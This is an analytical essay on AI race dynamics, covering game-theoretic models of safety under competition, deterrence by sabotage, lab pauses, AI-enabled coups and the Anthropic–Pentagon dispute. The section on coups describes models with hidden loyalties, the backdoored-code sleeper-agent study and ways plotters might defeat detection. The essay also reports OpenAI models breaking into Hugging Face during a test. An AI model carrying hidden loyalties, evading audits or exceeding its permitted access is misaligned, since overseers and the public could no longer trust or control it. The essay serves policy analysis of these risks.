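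Anthropic has also made a larger sacrifice by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic accepted that risk, so developers don't always act on the incentive to hurry.

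### The case for using a lead quickly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a forceful case for seizing a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on AI and national power. He argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company could run a vast number of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting systems would then speed up other research, including work on weapons. A country that began this process only months before its rivals could gain an overwhelming military advantage.

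Aschenbrenner compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He puts the gap in military technology at perhaps 20 or 30 years. He also thinks that a lead makes safety easier, because a country that is comfortably ahead can use some of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment. On this view, the leader should use its models early to gain time to be cautious later.

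The first part of the argument has held up fairly well. METR's estimate is far below a tenfold speed-up, but it suggests that AI already helps build better AI, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. METR's staff weren't confident about this and had changed their minds several times as they received more data.

The military conclusion depends on a much larger speedup. If AI research went ten times as fast as normal, u would be 9, and five months of exclusive use would add 45 months to a five-month lead, putting the leader about four years ahead in AI. To get 20 years ahead in those five months, it would need to work 48 times as fast as normal. Four years of AI progress might still transform other technologies, since a year's progress in AI isn't the same as a year's progress in tanks. But someone would still have to build the new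 weapons, and faster research doesn't by itself speed up manufacturing.

Slow adoption is therefore a serious objection to the military case. A government that has given itself until 2035 to replace its encryption may not be able to adopt radically new weapons within a few months. The objection is much weaker for AI research, because a company that trains a new model can use it in its own work.

Early use may also reveal the capability and so shorten the lead. Selling a model lets rivals distil it, and a cyberattack leaves traces that investigators can study. Even announcing that something is possible shows others where to look. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Internal research reveals the least, so a holder that wants to use its advantage without losing it would probably use the model to build a successor and say little.

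Returns may diminish as well. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Employees may overestimate how productive they are, and METR's staff found the answers hard to interpret. Another possible reason is that some of the work hasn't sped up. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that if everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it 12 times as fast cuts a 100-hour job to 54 hours, so the researcher works 1.85 times as fast. Instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. A model that could also choose and interpret experiments would raise the limit.

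Finally, a growing lead may never become decisive. Suppose the leader starts five months ahead and its new model doubles its research speed. When the rival gets an equally good model five months later, it is behind by ten months of normal progress. But it now also works at double speed, so it can reach the leader's position at that point in five months. The gap in capability has doubled, but the rival is still five months behind. If it follows the same path, the delay will stay at five months however much research speeds up.

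The leader would have to do something within those five months that the rival couldn't undo or survive. The US was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own or force a lasting settlement on it. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligent systems could do things a small stock of bombs couldn't, such as find and disable an opponent's nuclear weapons. That might be true of a system decades ahead of its rivals, but by METR's estimate, five months of exclusive use adds less than four months to a lead.

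## When early use becomes a race, and what it does to safety

A company is racing if it cuts its safety tests short because somebody else might get there first. Expecting to lose its advantage in a few months is not enough, since it might accept the loss and finish the tests anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a competitor would give up in a race and how that changes with the number of competitors. Later researchers have built on the model, which appeared in a journal in 2016.

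### How much safety a race costs

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

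Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams tend to differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All teams then face the same choice, and the equilibrium is a safety level that no team wants to change if the others keep to it. To find it, imagine one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

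- *The gain.* Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
- *The loss.* It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The two are equal when se/μ = 1/n. Since safety can't exceed 1, the equilibrium is

s = the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne).

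When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

The result is easy to check for two teams. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so it succeeds 25% of the time. If one team dropped to 0.4 while the other stayed at 0.5, it would win 59.5% of the time but succeed only 23.8% of the time. If it rose to 0.6 instead, it would succeed 24.3% of the time, so neither change is worth making. If both took complete precautions, each would succeed 50% of the time, twice as often. But either could then raise its success rate to about 54% by cutting its safety to 0.9, so they wouldn't stay there.

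Less enmity makes the race safer. When e = 0.5, two teams take complete precautions, and the risk with five teams falls from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that enough precautions would remove all the danger, which may be too optimistic about AI.

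In the model, n is the number of developers, so adding users doesn't increase it. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a race just because many people can use a product. Wider access increases n when it creates another serious developer, for instance if a laboratory uses published weights or distillation to get close to the frontier. Criminals who download the same weights increase the risk of misuse without increasing n.

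### What rivals know about each other

In the model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the fewest precautions, because taking risks is their best chance of winning. With two teams and e = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Until it reaches the maximum, the leader therefore chooses more safety when its closest rival is further behind.

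The table shows the risk of disaster at e = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because a weak team that takes risks with safety is less likely to beat all the others.

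These results assume that the highest score is certain to win, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the weaker side win sometimes. For two states with performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. If one state is ahead by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52% at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

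More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the winner. When states can see each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, private information becomes safer at a decisiveness of m = 6.

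AI laboratories know a fair amount about each other from public benchmarks, though not about unreleased models. The leading American companies have similar capabilities. Publishing test results should calm them down if a few months' lead matters little, but could make them more reckless if that lead decides who dominates the world.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases from the Cold War, one for each combination of a large or small gap and private or public information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the US had 40. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting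 off a race. Four hand-picked cases can't test the model, though. Khrushchev's boasts were also hardly secret, and count as private information only because the Americans couldn't verify them.

The loser of a race can also cause a disaster. In a version of the model where both sides run risky tests, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that each side took fewer precautions, because it bore the full disadvantage of slowing down but controlled only part of the danger. AI development resembles this version more than the original. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and it would have made no difference to Hugging Face whether OpenAI was first or third in the race.

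A state that is behind seems more likely to gamble if it is very hostile to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of two competing states, a laggard that is only moderately adversarial doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the related finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This complicates the case for a big lead, which may make the leader more careful but a bitter rival less careful.

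### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. (The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare if they don't trust the others to stay.)

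Beliefs about losing control of AI can turn one game into the other. Suppose that two states each get 3 points if both hold back. A state that races alone and wins gets 4, and one that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If both race, each can expect 2. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that any race has a probability d of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth

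4 × (1 − d),

which is less than 3 if d is above 25%. At that point, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too.

| Chance that racing ends in disaster | Value of racing alone | Value if both race | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | No certainty is enough |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.8 | No certainty is enough |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 88% |
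| 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 36% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that fear of disaster first makes restraint attractive and then reduces the trust that restraint requires.

Fear of losing control of AI can prevent a race only if both governments share it. If one puts d at 10% and the other at 40%, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will race because it expects this. A government that privately puts d at 40% may also race if it wrongly believes its rival is unconcerned. Publishing evidence of loss-of-control risks could therefore help even if neither government changes its estimate of d, by showing each what the other believes.

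Experts disagree about d. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. This is not an estimate of d, because an AI system could seek power and fail to get it. But if researchers are this divided, governments could easily end up on opposite sides of the 25% line.

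The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. In the table, a rival's victory is worth no more than a disaster. Suppose instead that a rival's victory is worth 1 point, and that the chance of disaster is 40% with one racer and 80% with two. If the rival races, holding back is then worth 0.6 points and racing is worth 0.4, so a state should hold back whatever its rival does.

More elaborate models reach conflicting conclusions. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to quit. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But in *Strategic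 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen if each side assumes that its rival will build the system anyway and that its own choice doesn't affect the chance of disaster. The catastrophe is then equally likely whether or not that side races, so its size doesn't affect the decision.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence imply that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a government that sees a rival about to succeed has good reason to attack the rival's data centres before it does. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state could also defeat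 the state that built it, if that state lost control.

The speed of progress makes this worse. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up and nobody would get a decisive advantage. A sudden jump is what the case for racing needs, but it would also leave the least time to check whether the system was under control. (Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country, so victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.)

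They also give an example of why a state might race despite knowing all this. In it, the US thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the US cared only about its own interests.

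In their payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. This helps explain why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the low threshold depends on valuing mutual restraint five times as highly as racing alone, which few supporters of a race would accept.

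Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which are visible to satellites. Inspectors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further checks. A treaty would cover only the largest projects, because ordinary AI is too widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or better algorithms, would make control harder.

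### Is racing in anyone's interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They start from the same prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 2, and revise it twice.

Their first change lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. Besides loss of control, they worry about misuse, preventive war, a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Solving the technical problem of making an AI do what its designers intend would directly address only loss of control. The other risks also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time. Racing also leaves less time for technical work. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half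 as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The second change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring domination. Dominating could require a very large lead, and rivals can steal weights, distil models or sabotage data centres to prevent one.

Here is the resulting matrix, with A's payoff first:

| | A holds back | A races |
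|---|---|---|
| B holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| B races | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if a dominant strategy must always do better than the alternative. If B holds back, A gets 3 whether it races or not, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse for A and sometimes better, so any doubt that B will hold back would be a reason for A to race.

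Their argument therefore works only if A's choice influences B's. They argue that it does, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. Suppose B holds back 80% of the time if A holds back, and 20% of the time if A races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to A, and racing 1.4. If the figures are instead 50% and 30%, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 1.6, so A does better by racing. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on how strong this influence is, which the paper doesn't measure.

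A July 2025 paper argued that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the many open-weight models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, judged that China still didn't appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China might cause China to start racing. Outsiders could have missed a secret programme, though one on the necessary scale would be hard to hide.

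### The case for staying ahead

People who favour keeping a lead reply that safety research needs frontier models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing down would also slow that research. This is partly right, but it is as much a reason to spend more time working with each new model as to build the next one quickly.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead gives a developer room to be cautious. The public-information version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, because the leader's safety level rises with its advantage. On this view, export controls on chips or better security against theft could make the leader safer without any agreement between rivals. Speeding up the leader can produce the same gap as holding a rival back, but it leaves the leader less time to study each generation of models.

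But the leader must actually use its lead to be cautious. ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, has argued that no lead will feel big enough. In the missile race, for example, the US learned in 1961 that it had ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

The remaining reply is that trust is a poor basis for national security. A democracy that holds back alone could end up at the mercy of a dictatorship, and governments do break treaties. This fear is reasonable, and it is why both papers against racing put so much weight on verification. If inspectors could detect a breach months before it brought a decisive advantage, the other side would have time to resume its own work, but not if the breach could succeed within weeks.

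### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can prevent a race without trusting each other. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state would try. Rivals might secretly corrupt a training run, launch an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but they recommend steps to keep it stable, such as warning clearly how each side would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

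In the example with invented payoffs, a credible threat of sabotage would discourage racing, as a fear of disaster does. A state that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 from racing successfully and 3 from holding back, so it should hold back too if the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using China as the state that feels threatened:

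1. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
2. If so, it sabotages American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months.
3. The US then backs down instead of risking a world war.

He gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25%. It would be 39% if each estimate were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

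Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely through espionage. But China may still not understand what a project will do, since many influential people there doubt that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence. The most important work may also be the hardest to see. Much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research came from unreleased models, so a rival watching product launches would have noticed it late.

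MAIM also creates an incentive for weak security. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want AI companies not to adopt the strictest protections, so that rivals can watch and sabotage them. Weak security could also let a state steal the weights, and a thief might publish or sell them, so a policy that eases tension between the superpowers could help criminals obtain the capability.

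*Is there a right moment to act?* The threatened state has to act after the danger becomes clear but before it is too late. If AI improves too quickly, the state won't have time to respond. If AI improves slowly, the state can catch up and has no need to attack. Delaney thinks that improvement over months or years would leave enough time to act. Yet there is no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable, and the leading state could add computing power and automate its research gradually. Delaney points out that unclear limits can still deter, because an opponent that doesn't know where the limit is may stay well below it.

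A successful attack might not hold AI back for long either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that bombing a data centre doesn't erase advances in algorithms, and that as chips and methods improve, developers will need fewer large, vulnerable sites. Sabotage might delay AI by a few years, which would be valuable if governments used the time well.

*Would an attack stay limited?* Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China, which both have nuclear weapons, going to war over research that looks harmless. But they note that the US risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if its rival's AI were evidently improving itself rapidly. Attackers would presumably start with hacking. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI helps companies secure their networks, missiles could be the only threat left. A state might then fire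 at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there.

MAIM can deter only if sabotage is easy enough to work and mild enough that the victim doesn't retaliate. This is most plausible for covert cyberattacks on poorly protected companies, and much less so for missile strikes on government facilities. But racing could also lead to war, and Rendall and colleagues worry that it would rush armies into automating decisions and leave each side unsure which was stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war, and there is no historical record of either that could settle the question.

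### Playing out a race

Some researchers study races by having people act them out, since history can't be rerun with fewer competitors. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and AI companies and make decisions over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. It describes races as destabilising and international cooperation as essential for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, as one would expect if theft can erase a lead.

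The exercise is useful for revealing moves that a formal model leaves out, such as a company resisting its own government, but it is poor evidence of how likely any outcome is. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is, so a catastrophe in the game partly reflects their assumptions. Players don't face a real election, bankruptcy or war, and there was no comparison group playing under different rules.

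A controlled experiment can vary one thing at a time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to less safe development. This fits the private-information model, in which weak teams gamble, better than the public-information model, in which the leader cuts safety because a rival is close. An idealised task is very different from a company with investors, regulators and staff who may resign, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to cut safety than of how often companies give in to it.

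### Pledges, pauses and pacing

In 2026 the companies have both raced and shown restraint. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the rule in the public-information model, where the leader's caution depends on its lead. A pause is therefore least likely when several companies are close together, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

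Yet both leading companies stopped some work that summer. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the company paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported.

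These pauses count against the idea that competition makes caution impossible. But they came after the companies' own models had caused trouble, when carrying on would also have hurt their reputations. The first pause also lasted only two weeks. If OpenAI had a three-month lead, that would have used up about 15% of it, and less if other work continued. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next main training run by at least six weeks is stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave up more.

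In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei proposed ways to make restraint less of a disadvantage for any one company. He suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Players in a stag hunt should behave this way, with one side's restraint encouraging the other's. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so the exchange doesn't show that either company would accept a slowdown that required a large sacrifice. Evaluators could still make a slowdown easier to agree on later, because each company would have better evidence of what the other was doing.

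Companies can't end the race alone. If the American laboratories all slowed down, Chinese ones would narrow the gap unless they slowed down too, and the American government might object long before the Chinese laboratories gained ground. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

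## When the holder is one's own government

One way to limit misuse by criminals and corner-cutting by competing developers is to give the strongest models to a lawful government and keep them from most other people. A government can repair its networks, pursue criminals and inspect laboratories, and in a democracy it answers to voters. But it also has an army, a police force and records on everyone who lives in the country, so giving it a powerful model could go wrong in very different ways.

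A government's use of AI could be lawful and still have bad effects. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few analysts can track a few people with such data, but an agency using a model might be able to track everyone without any change in the law.

*Unlawful use by officials.* In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator that staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems in 12 confirmed cases since 2003, several times to spy on romantic partners.

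A small group might use AI to seize power. For example, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might use it to get rid of elections or make the courts powerless.

New laws can deal with harmful uses that are currently legal, and inspectors, access logs and courts can be used to catch officials who break the law. These measures do little against people who control the inspectors and ignore the courts.

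### Replacing people who might refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to plot a coup, and that established democracies are also at risk. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn the existing armed forces against the state, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

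Even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out decrees, and either group can obstruct a ruler by refusing. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but 190 members still managed to vote against the decree. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could do these people's jobs while being loyal only to the leader.

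Suppose a coup needs 20 units to obey, and each independently obeys with a probability of 80%. The chance that all of them obey is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%.

If AI replaces 15 of the units and always obeys, only five can still refuse, and the chance rises to 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Military units watch one another, so either refusal or obedience can spread from a few units to many. Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded.

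AI might even refuse more reliably than people do. Suppose a developer trains military models to reject orders to attack a parliament, and the training has a 95% chance of working. The plot then succeeds only if the training fails and all five human units obey. The probability of that is 1.6%, about the same as with 20 human units. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so the outcome depends almost entirely on one piece of training instead of on 15 human units deciding separately. If the leader chooses the training, the probability rises back to 33%.

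A more practical objection is that a model can't guard a television station. An army without soldiers would need huge numbers of robots, which take years to build. Office work needs no robots, so a government could probably replace reluctant clerks, censors and investigators long before it could replace its infantry. That makes AI more useful at first to an elected leader who is gradually removing checks on their power than to an officer attempting a military coup.

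### Hidden loyalties and access for a few

A model could also be secretly loyal to someone involved in its training. It would behave normally for its users, including the army, until that person needed it. If it helped train its successors, it might pass this loyalty on to them.

Some evidence suggests that training can hide such behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Anthropic later detected such models by examining their internal activity, though a serious plotter would try to defeat such tests.

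Inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than waiting years and then helping with a coup in circumstances nobody could rehearse. The plotter couldn't test the loyalty openly, and any engineer working on the model might notice it. That protection weakens as AI does more of the research and people examine less of it.

Davidson and colleagues' other concern is exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government might keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development to themselves, and gradually gain enough power to stage a coup. Their advantage could be over other AI projects or over colleagues within their own project.

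Leads between laboratories seem to last only months. That is a fair objection to the idea that one country could dominate the world with a model, but a weaker objection to the idea of a coup at home. A Chinese model as good as the best American one wouldn't protect the US Congress from a plot inside the US government. The plotters would need a lead over judges, opposition parties, journalists and the rest of the civil service, who may have no access to unreleased models, and they may need it for only a few days.

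Each of these conditions can raise the risk without the others, so multiplying their probabilities as if all of them were required would be a mistake. For example, a workforce openly loyal to the president is dangerous even if it has no secrets. However, the whole argument depends on AI that is good at a wide range of work, and current models have shown their ability much more clearly in hacking than in running a country.

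Plotters who used AI to seize power would risk the system keeping that power for itself if it had goals of its own. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to supervise it.

### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

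Buying from several suppliers helps only if the systems check one another. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of selling a model with a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, the risk is 5%. With three, the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises to 14%, so the government is worse off if a single disloyal model can do the damage. If every important action requires two suppliers' models to agree, the plotter needs at least two disloyal models, and the chance of that is only 0.7%. (This assumes independence. A president who could pressure one supplier could probably pressure all three.)

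Access to AI systems could be shared more widely without including criminals, because the extra holders don't have to be members of the public. They could be a legislature's own technical staff, a court's experts and independent auditors. Rules are harder to protect, because a leader may be able to dismiss the people who enforce them. They are more likely to survive if the models are also trained to follow them and people outside the executive can inspect that training.

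### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

In 2026 Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can limit how a government uses a model. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats nearly all of them as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By January 2026 its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce these terms, so it relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow them.

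In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts, not only Anthropic's, permit any lawful use.

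Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security and label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

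Amodei still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

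### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each law has its own route for appeals. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, as described in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The courts' main rulings also differed:

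| | Court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the legal sense, when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motive was irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government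 could now give this label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review adds that a software company might qualify because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The difference in wording between the two laws explains much of the split, but not the disagreement about free speech. Lin pointed out that just after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and telling Anthropic that "we are very close here", which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals judges noted that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the contract dispute, not the advocacy, had led to the ban. Both inferences are reasonable, because by February the company's refusal and its criticism were hard to separate.

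The Pentagon's stated fear resembles Davidson's hidden loyalties, except that the supplier would be the one keeping the secret. In the California case, the government accepted that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running in a national security system. It also conceded that these models are no riskier than any other "black box" AI. These concessions badly weaken the case against Anthropic in particular, but the second means that the government can't rule out sabotage by its other suppliers either.

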